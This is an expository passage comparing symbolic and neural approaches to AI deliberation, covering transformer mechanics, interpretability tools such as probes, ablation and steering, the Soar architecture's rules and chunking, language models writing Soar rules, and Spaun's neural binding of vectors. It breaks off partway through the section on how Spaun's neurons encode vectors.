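# Symbolic and neural models of deliberation in AI systems: efficiency, interpretability and control

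## Two ways to build a machine that deliberates

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents deliberate, which means they form intermediate results, such as a subgoal or a candidate plan, and use them to decide what to do. Since the 1950s researchers have built such agents in two main ways. Symbolic systems apply explicit rules to symbols, much as a person works through algebra on paper. Neural networks pass numbers through many simple connected units, and a training procedure sets the strength of the connections without a programmer writing rules. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, but many working systems combine both approaches. The choice affects an agent's efficiency, how far people can follow its reasoning and how easily they can change the way it works.

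The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) describes deliberation as deciding which actions to take, and how, by using predictive models to simulate what an action would do. In one of its examples, a bird turns its eyes, head and body to keep a moving target in view. The bird has a purpose, but it is mostly reacting, because each signal leads straight to a movement. In another example, a bird drops stones into a pitcher until the water lifts a floating worm within reach. This bird is deliberating, because no single stone raises the water enough. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) lists the components of deliberation as a representation of the problem, a solver and a goal.

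The boundary between deliberation and routine action is not sharp. A driverless train needs little deliberation of its own because its designers did the deliberating in advance, and an agent that has reasoned through a task many times can compile the result into a fast routine. The textbook also excludes purely internal computation, such as deducing that Socrates is mortal. That exclusion suits robots, but the wider sense of deliberation, as computation with intermediate results before acting, is more useful for a system whose only action is to print an answer or a proof.

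### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon (1975) gave the symbolic approach its best-known statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions and the processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. The system can therefore both rewrite and run a stored list of instructions.

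Newell and Simon hypothesised that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Sufficient" means that someone could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "Necessary" is the bolder claim that anything generally intelligent, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Part of their evidence was the lack of a specific rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had produced a mechanism precise enough to test. That part of the evidence has weakened the most, because neural networks are now a rival that anyone can run.

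In the lecture's account, stating a problem for such a system means giving it a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. In chess, the test for checkmate is easy, but nobody has a generator that yields only winning moves. A program therefore generates alternatives and uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far each position is from the goal, to choose which to explore first. Newell and Simon assumed that a researcher could find the flaw in a failing program by opening it and looking at a few runs. Soar, an agent architecture built on IF-THEN rules, belongs to this tradition.

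### Units and weights

A unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, but the weights normally stay fixed while the network processes it. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) traces the development of neural networks from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 through backpropagation to modern deep learning. Backpropagation is a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error.

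Training follows a standard recipe, which *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes as updating the parameters again and again from the gradients of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

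### One decision, worked both ways

A symbolic program can represent the decision whether to carry an umbrella as a single rule: IF raining AND going out THEN take umbrella. A single neural unit can make the same decision. It has one input for each condition, which is 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. Both inputs have a weight of 1, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 1.5.

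| Raining | Going out | Weighted sum | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |

The rule and the unit agree in all four cases, so nobody could tell them apart by their behavior alone. A reader can see the rule's two conditions, the word that joins them and the action directly, but has to do the arithmetic to discover that the unit's two weights of 1 and threshold of 1.5 amount to "and". Other numbers can give the same four answers, such as weights of 0.7 and 0.9 with a threshold of 1.2.

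If the owner wants the umbrella whenever it rains, whether or not they are going out, deleting "going out" from the rule is enough. In the unit, raising the weight on rain from 1 to 2 has the same effect, since rain alone now gives 2 and going out alone still gives 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would be wrong, though it looks just as plausible, because it turns "and" into "or", and the owner would also take the umbrella when going out on dry days. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.9 changes none of the unit's decisions.

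Unlike the rule, which needs somebody to decide beforehand what counts as raining, the unit accepts degrees. If the input for rain is 0.8, for a strong chance of rain, the sum on the way out is 1.8 and the decision is to take the umbrella. If it is 0.4, the sum is 1.4 and the decision is to leave it at home. The unit's weights and threshold can also be learned from examples. Gradient descent doesn't work with a hard step, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so builders replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If the weights and threshold start at zero, the output is 0.5 for every input. For a rainy day at home, the right answer is 0, so the output is 0.5 too high, and a gradient step lowers the weight on rain and raises the threshold. The weight on going out doesn't change, because its input was 0. Enough such steps over the four cases produce weights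 and a threshold that work, though rarely 1, 1 and 1.5.

Deliberation begins when the result of one step feeds another. Strictly, neither version deliberates yet, because each goes directly from input to action in one step. In a rule system, a further step could follow if "take umbrella" went into memory and matched a rule about an umbrella left in the car, producing a detour to the garage. In a network, the unit's activation would become an input to units in the next layer.

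With three numbers, the arithmetic is only a minor inconvenience. A network with millions of units is hard to interpret for a different reason. The toy example's inputs and output were labelled, but nobody labels the units in the middle of a trained network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside networks, report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if few are active at once. Editing one weight may therefore disturb several unrelated behaviours. The network may also use a method that no person would have guessed. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, and researchers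 understood this only in retrospect.

Sets of rules also get harder to understand as they grow. Cyc, a project that has been writing common sense down as logic since 1984, holds more than 25 million axioms. Each is legible on its own, but it is harder to understand how they interact.

### How a transformer produces a token

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that reads and writes text as tokens (words or word fragments). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is tens of thousands long in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes an update from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total, called the residual stream,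 equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer consists of an ordinary network of units, which works on every position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to and including it, converts the match scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds a mix of those positions' "value" vectors in those proportions. In "It was raining, so Anna took her", a head could carry information from "raining" to the last position, where it would raise the score of "umbrella" as the next word.

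*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that after the last layer, the model projects the final vector onto its vocabulary, which gives every possible token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) describes how the temperature, top-k and top-p settings affect this choice. The model divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get about 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. Top-k and top-p limit sampling to the most likely tokens. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

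An intermediate result can therefore be either in the activations while the model computes one token, or in text that the model has already written and now takes as input. Anyone can read the text, but people need interpretability tools to read the activations.

### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information, such as whether a sentence mentions rain, from a network's activations. If the probe works, the activations contain that information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, so the network may never use the information.

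Ablation tests whether a network uses a component, or a direction in the space of activations, by removing it and checking what stops working. If the rain input of the umbrella unit is fixed at 0, the sum never exceeds 1, so the umbrella is never taken. Activation patching is a gentler method that swaps in activations from another input. If activations from "the capital of Italy is" replace those from "the capital of France is" at some point in the network, and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, then that point carried the identity of the country. Both methods can push a network into states that never occurred in training, which makes odd results hard to interpret.

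Steering changes behaviour by editing an internal state. In a neural network, this usually means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs. For instance, adding 1 to the umbrella unit's sum makes the machine bring the umbrella whenever either condition holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says that steering gives precise control without retraining, but that it depends on good steering vectors and it is unclear how well it generalises.

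### Three yardsticks

Efficiency covers the resources needed to build a system and those it uses to solve each problem, and a system can do well on one but poorly on the other. Scientific American's 2025 feature *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes rule databases as hard to build and slow to search, and neural networks as fast but dependent on large amounts of data. It also reports that combining the two can reduce the data needed. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, estimates that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. With a symbolic program handling the relations between objects, a tenth of that was enough, and a hundredth still gave 92%.

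Interpretability is how well a reader can explain and predict a system's behaviour from its internals. Sharkey and colleagues require that this knowledge let us predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or serve some other practical use. The standard is rightly demanding, because a readable account of a system need not be faithful, meaning that it need not reflect the computation behind the answer. The umbrella rule is both readable and faithful, since the program runs the same text that the reader reads. A programmer's comment beside the rule is readable but not necessarily faithful, since the program would run the same even if the comment were years out of date. A language model's written reasoning falls somewhere between the two, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not fully match the process behind the answer.

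Researchers' own accounts of a network can fail in the same way. One popular method represents activations as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary, which people find much easier to label. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with such a reconstruction, from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model's language modelling fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute, because the reconstruction left out information the network had been using.

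Control is how precisely and reliably someone can change a system's behaviour. A precise change alters only the intended behaviour, which the threshold of 0.5 failed to do. A reliable change also holds in situations that nobody tested. Control does not strictly require interpretability, since retraining on new examples can change a network that no one has interpreted. But without interpretability, people have to check precision and reliability by testing behaviour case by case.

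### Rules inside networks

"Symbolic" and "neural" can describe different levels of one system. Neural networks usually run as programs on digital computers, and Newell and Simon noted that their symbol systems closely resemble general-purpose computers. Such a network is therefore trivially symbolic at the level of machine code. The label is informative only at the level where the intermediate results of deliberation are represented. Even at that level, a network may implement rules, as the umbrella unit implements "and".

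Large networks can arrive at something similar through training alone. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Llama3-70B on sequences of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", the right way to finish "key map" is "key". The model was right 95% of the time, and the researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers convert words into something like the variables A and B, heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in late layers look up the word that the variable stands for. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers ablated the most important heads in any group. Ablating the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost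 all were gone.

This finding, like the brain model Spaun, bears on an old dispute over whether networks can represent structure at all. Llama still does not quite qualify as a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense. They required that a symbol be free to designate any expression, but the variables in Llama carried traces of the particular words, and Yang and colleagues call the mechanism approximate.

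Correct answers alone do not show whether a model has such a mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. They edited the activations to swap role A for role B and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. The edit worked 98% of the time when any word could play either role in training, but almost never when each word kept to one role, although both sets of models had near-perfect scores on familiar data. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models from the fixed-role training failed if their vocabulary was 100 words, while models with larger vocabularies coped. Plain multilayer networks with no attention showed the same dependence on the training data, so the transformer's design does not explain why the rule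 emerges.

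## Soar: deliberation by explicit rules

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes to which a builder adds knowledge of a particular task, mostly as IF-THEN rules. It dates from the early 1980s. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), it rests on the hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the human mind functions. The brain model Spaun instead starts from neurons, which it simulates to select rule-like actions. Soar agents have run robots, played computer games and flown simulated aircraft, all using the same underlying program.

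### Memory, rules and operators

A Soar agent's working memory holds its current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes this memory as a graph of symbols. Each element is a triple of an identifier, an attribute and a value. The value can be another identifier, which links triples together, and every element must connect, directly or through others, to a root node called the state. For example, representing two empty jugs takes eight triples. Two link the state to the jugs, and each jug has three more for its volume, its contents and the space left in it.

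Soar stores its knowledge of what to do in production rules, which test and change working memory. Many rule systems select and fire one matching rule per cycle, so each rule is a candidate action. In Soar, the candidate actions are operators, such as "fill the three-gallon jug", and separate rules propose, evaluate and apply them. The proposal rule for filling is, in effect, "IF a jug has space left, THEN propose filling that jug". With two empty jugs, the rule fires twice and produces two operators.

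Evaluation rules then attach preferences to operators. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark two as equally good, mark one as best or worst, or reject one. It can also be a number that represents the reward the agent expects from the operator. Reinforcement learning adjusts this number with experience.

Soar's decision cycle has five phases. In the input phase, data from the sensors and from long-term memory enter working memory. In the elaboration phase, rules fire in parallel to describe the situation, propose operators and evaluate them. In one of Laird's examples, a robot's rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away, so that other rules can test the mark instead of the distance. Anything these rules add lasts only while their conditions hold. If a rule proposes moving forward because the path is clear, Soar removes the proposal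 when someone steps into the path.

When no more rules fire or retract, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. In the application phase, that operator's rules make lasting changes to working memory, so a filled jug remains full. The output phase sends commands to the motors or other modules, and the cycle begins again.

### A tie between two jugs

In a standard exercise for Soar programmers, an agent has a well and two unmarked jugs, one holding five gallons and the other three, and must get exactly one gallon into the smaller jug. The agent can fill a jug, empty it, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The shortest solution takes four moves and ends with five gallons in the large jug and one in the small.

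| Large jug, small jug | Operators proposed | Move on the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | fill large; fill small | fill small |
| 0, 3 | fill large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |
| 3, 0 | fill large; fill small; empty large; pour large into small | fill small |
| 3, 3 | fill large; empty large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |

The simplest program marks every operator as "indifferent", so Soar picks among them at random. *Part V* of Soar's own tutorial advises against this, because "indifferent" should mean that the programmer knows the options are equally good, not that the programmer doesn't know which is better. Without the mark, the agent starts with two proposals and no basis for choosing between them, so the selection procedure fails.

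Such a failure is called an impasse, and Laird distinguishes three types. In the first, no operator is proposed. In the second, several are proposed, but the preferences among them are insufficient (a tie) or contradictory (a conflict). In the third, one operator stays selected from cycle to cycle, usually because the agent has no rule for carrying it out. In each case Soar creates a substate, a new node in working memory that records the type of impasse and links back to the state above. The same decision cycle runs inside the substate, and another impasse there creates another substate, so Soar needs no separate planning module.

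When the two jug operators tie, general-purpose rules that come with Soar propose evaluating each one. No rule can evaluate an operator in one step, so a second impasse follows, and in its substate the agent tries the operator on a copy of the jugs. The agent must copy the jug objects themselves. If it copies only the state's links to them, both states share the same jugs, and filling a jug in the simulation also fills it in the original state.

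Suppose the agent first imagines filling the small jug. The result, (0, 3), is neither the goal nor a repeat, so the search continues with a new tie among three operators. Emptying the small jug leads back to (0, 0), which a rule counts as a failure because the same state already appears higher in the stack. Pouring the small jug into the large one instead leads to (3, 0), filling the small jug again leads to (3, 3), and a second pour leads to (5, 1). There a rule detects the goal, and the last pour receives a "best" preference. Starting with the large jug also works, but that route takes nine more moves unless the agent empties the jug and starts again, and a depth-first search may find it first.

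Deliberation in a substate takes time, so an agent can track the time and settle for a poor or even random choice. It also keeps responding to changes in the outside world. In Laird's example, a robot is stuck choosing among several blocks when a person takes away all but one. Soar retracts the proposals for the missing blocks, leaving only one option, and the substate disappears with its unfinished reasoning.

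### Chunking

Without learning, the agent would use the solution only to settle the most recent tie, and then work it out again for the tie above. Chunking prevents this by turning the result of a substate into a new rule. Soar looks up the rule that produced the result and the memory elements it matched. Elements that belong to the state above become conditions of the new rule. For elements that existed only in the substate, Soar goes back to the rules that made them, and so on until every condition has a source outside. It then replaces the names of particular objects with variables. For the last pour, the new rule reads roughly as follows:

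- IF the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug,
- AND the three-gallon jug holds three gallons,
- AND the five-gallon jug holds three gallons,
- AND pouring the small jug into the large one is among the proposed operators,
- THEN mark that operator as best.

The next time the agent reaches (3, 3), this rule fires during elaboration and there is no tie. With a similar rule for each row of the table, the agent makes the four moves without look-ahead, because it has compiled slow, sequential reasoning into rules that match in parallel.

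If the reasoning behind a chunk is faulty, the chunk will be too. In another exercise from the Soar tutorial, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A rough heuristic that counts the people already on the desired bank makes the search much faster when chunking is off, but worsens performance when chunking is on, because the agent stores the heuristic's mistakes as permanent rules. Laird adds that chunking requires substate decisions that always give the same result, so Soar does not use it when numeric preferences made the decision.

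### The cost of matching

Soar matches rules against working memory with the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s. Rete compiles the conditions of all the rules into one network and stores partial matches there. This uses more memory but saves time, because Rete processes only what has changed instead of comparing every rule with the whole of working memory on every cycle. When the agent fills the small jug, for example, the jug's contents and the space left in it change, so Rete updates only the parts of the network that test those two facts. Rete also needs to test a condition that several rules share, such as "the state has a jug", only once.

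Soar's matching network can still be slow in the worst case. If a rule has five conditions that form a chain, and each link can match ten elements, the network may have to store 100,000 combinations. Chunking can produce such rules because it combines conditions from many steps of reasoning. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that these "expensive chunks" could make an agent slower overall even though it solved problems in fewer steps. They proposed restricting the language so that each attribute of an object has only one value. In the jug problem, "jug" would have to become "small jug" and "large jug". Matching would then be fast, but filling a jug would take two rules instead of one, and what the agent learned about one jug would no longer carry over to the other.

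Large numbers of rules turned out to be more manageable. In 1993 Robert Doorenbos described a Soar system that had learned 113,938 rules. Plain Rete slowed down as such systems grew, because each change in memory affected more rules. Doorenbos modified it to skip parts of the network that could not currently complete a match, and two of the systems then passed 100,000 rules without slowing down much. Laird reports that building chunks in current Soar adds minimal overhead and that the gains are far larger. The size of working memory still matters a good deal, so Soar keeps facts in a separate long-term store and retrieves them when a rule triggers a lookup.

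The best-known test of a large hand-built agent is TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft and had more than 5,000 rules by the late 1990s. Its operators formed a hierarchy, in which an abstract operator, such as intercepting an enemy plane, led to a substate with more specific operators. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 training exercise, Synthetic Theater of War, for 48 hours without a break. It could also take new orders in flight and coordinate with people. The earlier conference version of the article calls the innovation "primarily a matter of scale and integration", which seems fair. The exercise established that thousands of rules could drive many pilots in real time on the computers of the day, but not how well those pilots fought.

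### What a trace explains

Soar can print a trace of a run. The briefest trace lists the operator selected in each cycle and any impasse, while the most detailed lists every rule that fired, the memory elements it matched, and what it added or removed. Chunking depends on the same kind of record. Laird notes that when a rule creates a memory element, Soar saves a copy of that rule firing.

At the level of rules, such a trace is causally complete, because working memory changes only through perception, retrieval from long-term memory, rules firing and retracting, and the architecture's fixed procedures, such as creating a substate. To find out why the agent poured, someone can trace the preference back to a rule, the rule to the facts it matched, and those facts to whatever put them there. They can test the explanation by deleting the rule and rerunning the agent. Like the umbrella rule, the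 trace is both readable and faithful, but on a much larger scale.

Some of Soar's decisions depend on numbers as well as rules. When the agent retrieves a fact, Soar scores each candidate by how recently and how often the agent has used it, plus some noise, and the agent's rules have no access to these scores. A learned numeric preference is visible in the trace, but a value such as 0.73 compresses a history of rewards into one number. If two operators are marked indifferent, Soar chooses between them at random.

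Explaining a run afterwards is also much easier than predicting one. A Soar rule seldom decides anything alone, because it adds a proposal or a preference to those of other rules. A set of 5,000 rules contains about 12.5 million pairs, and nobody reviews them all. Even a few rules can produce an error, as the missionaries puzzle shows. With two missionaries, two cannibals and the boat on the right bank, the agent simulates sending one missionary across alone, finds that the cannibals would then outnumber the one who stays, and learns a rule to reject the move. But the learned rule rejects any operator that moves one missionary, including the one that sends a missionary and a cannibal together. That move is safe and lies on the path to the solution, so the agent may stop halfway.

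Every rule involved looks reasonable, but the one that applies a crossing causes the error because it handles missionaries and cannibals separately and never checks how many kinds of passenger are on board. Chunking copies only conditions that some rule tested, so the chunk could not include the condition "and no cannibals". The tutorial's fix adds one test to the application rule, and the agent then learns to reject only crossings by a lone missionary. Laird says that a recent redesign of chunking by Mazin Assanie ensures that chunks are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. That is a strong guarantee about compilation, but it does not correct errors in the original reasoning.

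### Changing what the agent does

Adding a rule to Soar requires no retraining, and the rule takes effect in the next cycle. The strongest way to exclude an operator is the "prohibit" preference. Unlike "reject", it holds even if another rule requires the operator, in which case the contradiction causes an impasse. Fixed rules like these also take precedence over learned numeric preferences, which Soar uses only when the other preferences do not settle the choice. A builder can therefore forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn the rest by trial and error.

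Suppose the owner of the jugs wants to save water and adds one rule: IF emptying a jug is among the proposed operators, THEN prohibit it. The four-move solution still works because it involves no emptying, but an agent that fills the large jug first can no longer reach the goal. From (5, 0) it can pour to reach (2, 3), pour back, or top up whichever jug has space, and eventually both jugs are full and no permitted move remains.

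Before the new rule, an agent that chose moves at random was certain to succeed eventually. Under the rule, let p be its chance of success from (0, 3) and q its chance from (3, 0). At (0, 3), one of the two permitted moves leads to (3, 0) and the other fills both jugs, so p = q/2. At (3, 0) there are three moves: one leads to (3, 3), where the chance of success is 1/2, one leads back to (0, 3), and one ends in failure. So q = 1/6 + p/3, which gives p = 1/10. Since the first move is right half the time, the overall chance of success is 1 in 20.

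An agent that looks ahead could avoid the trap, but only after a second addition to the rules. The existing rules count a repeated state as a failure but don't cover a state with no permitted moves, so the search would reach an impasse at an imagined (5, 3) and stay stuck there. Old chunks can also cause errors. If an earlier run found the long route, the agent may have learned a rule that marks filling the large jug as best, and that rule keeps firing after the change that made it wrong. The edit does exactly what is written, which no one can guarantee for a changed weight in a network, but its consequences still need testing.

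### Who writes the rules

The oldest practical objection to systems like Soar is that people have to write the rules, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The work is slow, requires someone who knows both the task and the rule language, and must be repeated for each new domain. Chunking helps only to a limited extent, because it compiles conclusions that the agent could already reach. For example, an agent with no rule for pouring can't discover pouring by reasoning about jugs. Reinforcement learning tunes choices among operators that people have already defined. Builders can load facts from existing databases into Soar's long-term memory, but the agent still needs rules to use them.

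Language models are a new source of rules. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had them write complete Soar programs for water-jug problems described in English. One model, the generator, drafts the rules using a searchable library of Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs the draft, and a second model, the critic, uses the trace and the number of decision cycles to suggest improvements. The best programs so far go back into the library, and the loop repeats. The test set had 100 problems, 20 of them with three jugs. Runs of more than 500,000 cycles counted as failures, and the shortest possible solutions averaged 7.97 cycles.

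| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, shown one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14.1 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 15.8 |

With no example to copy, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max produced a working program. Feedback from real runs made the largest difference, since removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23% and raised the average number of cycles back to nearly 3,000 times the minimum. The programs the loop produced are also readable. For jugs of seven and nine litres and a goal of one litre, the seventeenth version predicted the result of each move and rejected any that led back to a state it had already visited. It needed 17.5 cycles on average, compared with a minimum of 13.

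The thousandfold saving in cycles overstates the advantage of the generated programs, because the hand-written rules were deliberately basic. The Soar tutorial covers avoiding repeated states, and according to comments in MetaCPAN's *water-jug*, a published copy of the program, remembering just the last operator greatly reduces the search. The generator's library also included modules for look-ahead and chunking. Rules written by a competent Soar programmer would have made a fairer comparison. The hand-written rules also solved every easy, medium and three-jug problem and failed only on hard ones, by running out of cycles, whereas the generated programs failed on some problems in every group. The cycle count also leaves out the language models' computation, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge is substantial. The experiment does show that a language model can write working Soar rules if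 it gets feedback from running them.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model within the deliberation of an agent that recommends films and local businesses. The model, DeepSeek-V3, first writes about 500 rules for each dataset. When Soar reaches an impasse, such as a tie between two films, a converter turns the contents of working memory into a structured question for the model. The model returns a choice and numbered reasons. A second converter turns the reasons into conditions and the choice into an action, and the result becomes a permanent rule.

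The main measure was how often the item a user chose next appeared among ten recommendations. On a set of about a million film ratings, CogRec scored 31.2%, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 queried directly and 29.6% for GPT4Rec, the best competing system. Soar alone scored 5.1%, but it had only about 20 hand-written rules, so its low score mostly reflects how little those rules cover. On Amazon film reviews and Yelp, CogRec's lead over GPT4Rec was again between one and two percentage points. CogRec also queried the language model less often as it served more users. A version that could not store new rules kept querying at the same high rate, and its recommendations were little better than those of the language model alone.

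Hu and colleagues call the resulting reasoning traces far more trustworthy than explanations composed after the fact. The traces do reliably show that a rule fired, but whether the rule is justified depends on the language model's output. Soar takes an ordinary chunk's conditions from a record of what the reasoning used, whereas a CogRec rule gets its conditions from the language model's explanation of its choice, which may not describe what produced the choice. The model might also have answered differently on another day, and Laird's restriction keeps such unrepeatable results out of chunks. The paper's example rule is also less selective than the answer it came from. The language model picked one film, *Blade Runner 2049*, because the user likes cyberpunk, but the rule proposes every candidate whose genre the user likes, so two cyberpunk films on the list would bring back the tie.

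Agents built around language models have so far borrowed Soar's mechanisms piecemeal. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, examined 42 recent systems and found that many recover from failures or store reusable skills, but none combines all three parts of Soar's method: identifying the type of impasse, working on it in an isolated substate, and compiling the solution into a rule. CogRec, which is not in their sample, comes close to this combination by running Soar itself. Fan and Lan propose testing whether the combination would improve a language agent.

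## Spaun: deliberation by simulated spiking neurons

Soar's memory holds "pour the small jug into the large one" as linked symbols, so a rule can distinguish the jug that pours from the one that fills. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs this kind of structure and that neural networks lack it. Spaun, a simulated brain of about 2.5 million neurons, is one of the most ambitious attempts to show that neural networks can have it. Eliasmith and colleagues introduced it in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Spaun takes images of digits and letters as input, writes with a simulated arm, and performs eight tasks with the same network. Its builders decided what each group of neurons would represent and calculated the connections to fit. In the Sokoban-playing network discussed later, the representations came from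 training, and researchers had to discover them.

### The objection from structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from a regularity they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think of pouring the small jug into the large one can also think of pouring the large jug into the small one. This is expected in a symbol system, because both thoughts arrange the same parts differently. A simple network with one unit each for "small", "large" and "pour" can't distinguish the two thoughts, because both switch on all three units. Giving each thought its own unit solves this, but then the ability to have one thought no longer explains the ability to have the other, and the network would need an unlimited number of units.

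They also anticipated the reply that someone could wire a network to imitate a symbol system. They did not object to this, but argued that such a network would only be the hardware on which the classical theory runs, as silicon is for Soar.

Paul Smolensky's answer, published in full in 1990, was to bind each item to its role by multiplication. Both are vectors, and their tensor product is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. Adding several such tables gives a single pattern for the whole thought, and with suitable role vectors, each item can be recovered exactly from the sum. However, the tables grow quickly. Binding two vectors of 500 numbers produces 250,000 numbers, and binding the result to a third vector of the same length produces 125 million.

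Tony Plate's alternative, from the 1990s, keeps the length fixed. Circular convolution adds up the table along its wrapped diagonals, which leaves a vector as long as the originals. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2017), in *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator*, give the formula for binding v and w, with n entries each, as

u_i = Σ_j v_j × w_((i − j) mod n)

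where "mod n" means that the count wraps round at the end of the vector.

Suppose a network must remember the list "2 7". Let TWO be (3, 1, 0, 0) and SEVEN be (0, 0, 1, 3), and let the positions be FIRST = (½, ½, ½, −½) and SECOND = (½, ½, −½, ½). The first entry of TWO bound to FIRST is 3 × ½ + 1 × (−½) = 1. The rest follow in the same way:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| TWO bound to FIRST | (1, 2, 2, −1) |
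| SEVEN bound to SECOND | (1, −1, 2, 2) |
| Sum of the two, stored as the memory | (2, 1, 4, 1) |
| Memory unbound with FIRST | (3, 2, 3, 0) |
| Memory unbound with SECOND | (0, 3, 2, 3) |

Unbinding means convolving the memory with a copy of the position vector in which the numbers after the first are in reverse order. The result for FIRST is only close to TWO, but its dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 11 with TWO and 3 with SEVEN, so a clean-up step can pick the right digit. For SECOND the scores are reversed. The list "7 2" would give a different memory, (4, 3, −2, 3), while adding TWO and SEVEN without binding them to positions gives (3, 1, 1, 3) in either order.

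With these position vectors, a single pair can be recovered exactly, so all the error here comes from the other pair. Random vectors add some error of their own. Each additional item increases the error, and longer vectors reduce it.

The replies show that a fixed set of units can hold an ordered structure and give back its parts, but they did not end the argument. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a symbol structure are physically present whenever the whole is, and can therefore have effects, whereas nobody can point to TWO in (2, 1, 4, 1). Defenders reply that a network can operate on the bound vector as a whole, and that researchers can use the errors of approximate unbinding to predict human mistakes, which they could not do with a perfect symbol store. Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a network can bind but doesn't have to, so binding makes systematicity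 possible without explaining why minds have it. This objection arguably applies to classical systems too, since a programmer can give Soar a rule for one of the two pours and leave out the other.

Researchers can use Spaun to test those predictions, but not to learn where the ability to bind comes from, because its designers built that ability in. In Li and Webb's small transformers, whether a comparable mechanism appeared depended on the training data.

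### How neurons carry a vector

Spaun uses simple neurons in which incoming current raises the voltage and some of the voltage leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse, and resets. A method called the Neural Engineering Framework turns vectors into spikes and back. *Nengo* (Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues, 2014) describes the method and the software that applies it.

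Each neuron i has an encoder e_i, which is the direction in vector space that excites it most, a gain g_i and a bias b_i. For a vector x, its firing rate is

a_i = G(g_i × (e_i · x) + b_i)

where G is the neuron's response to current. To recover the vector, a reader multiplies each neuron's smoothed spikes by a decoder d_i and adds up the results:

estimate of x = Σ_i a_i × d_i

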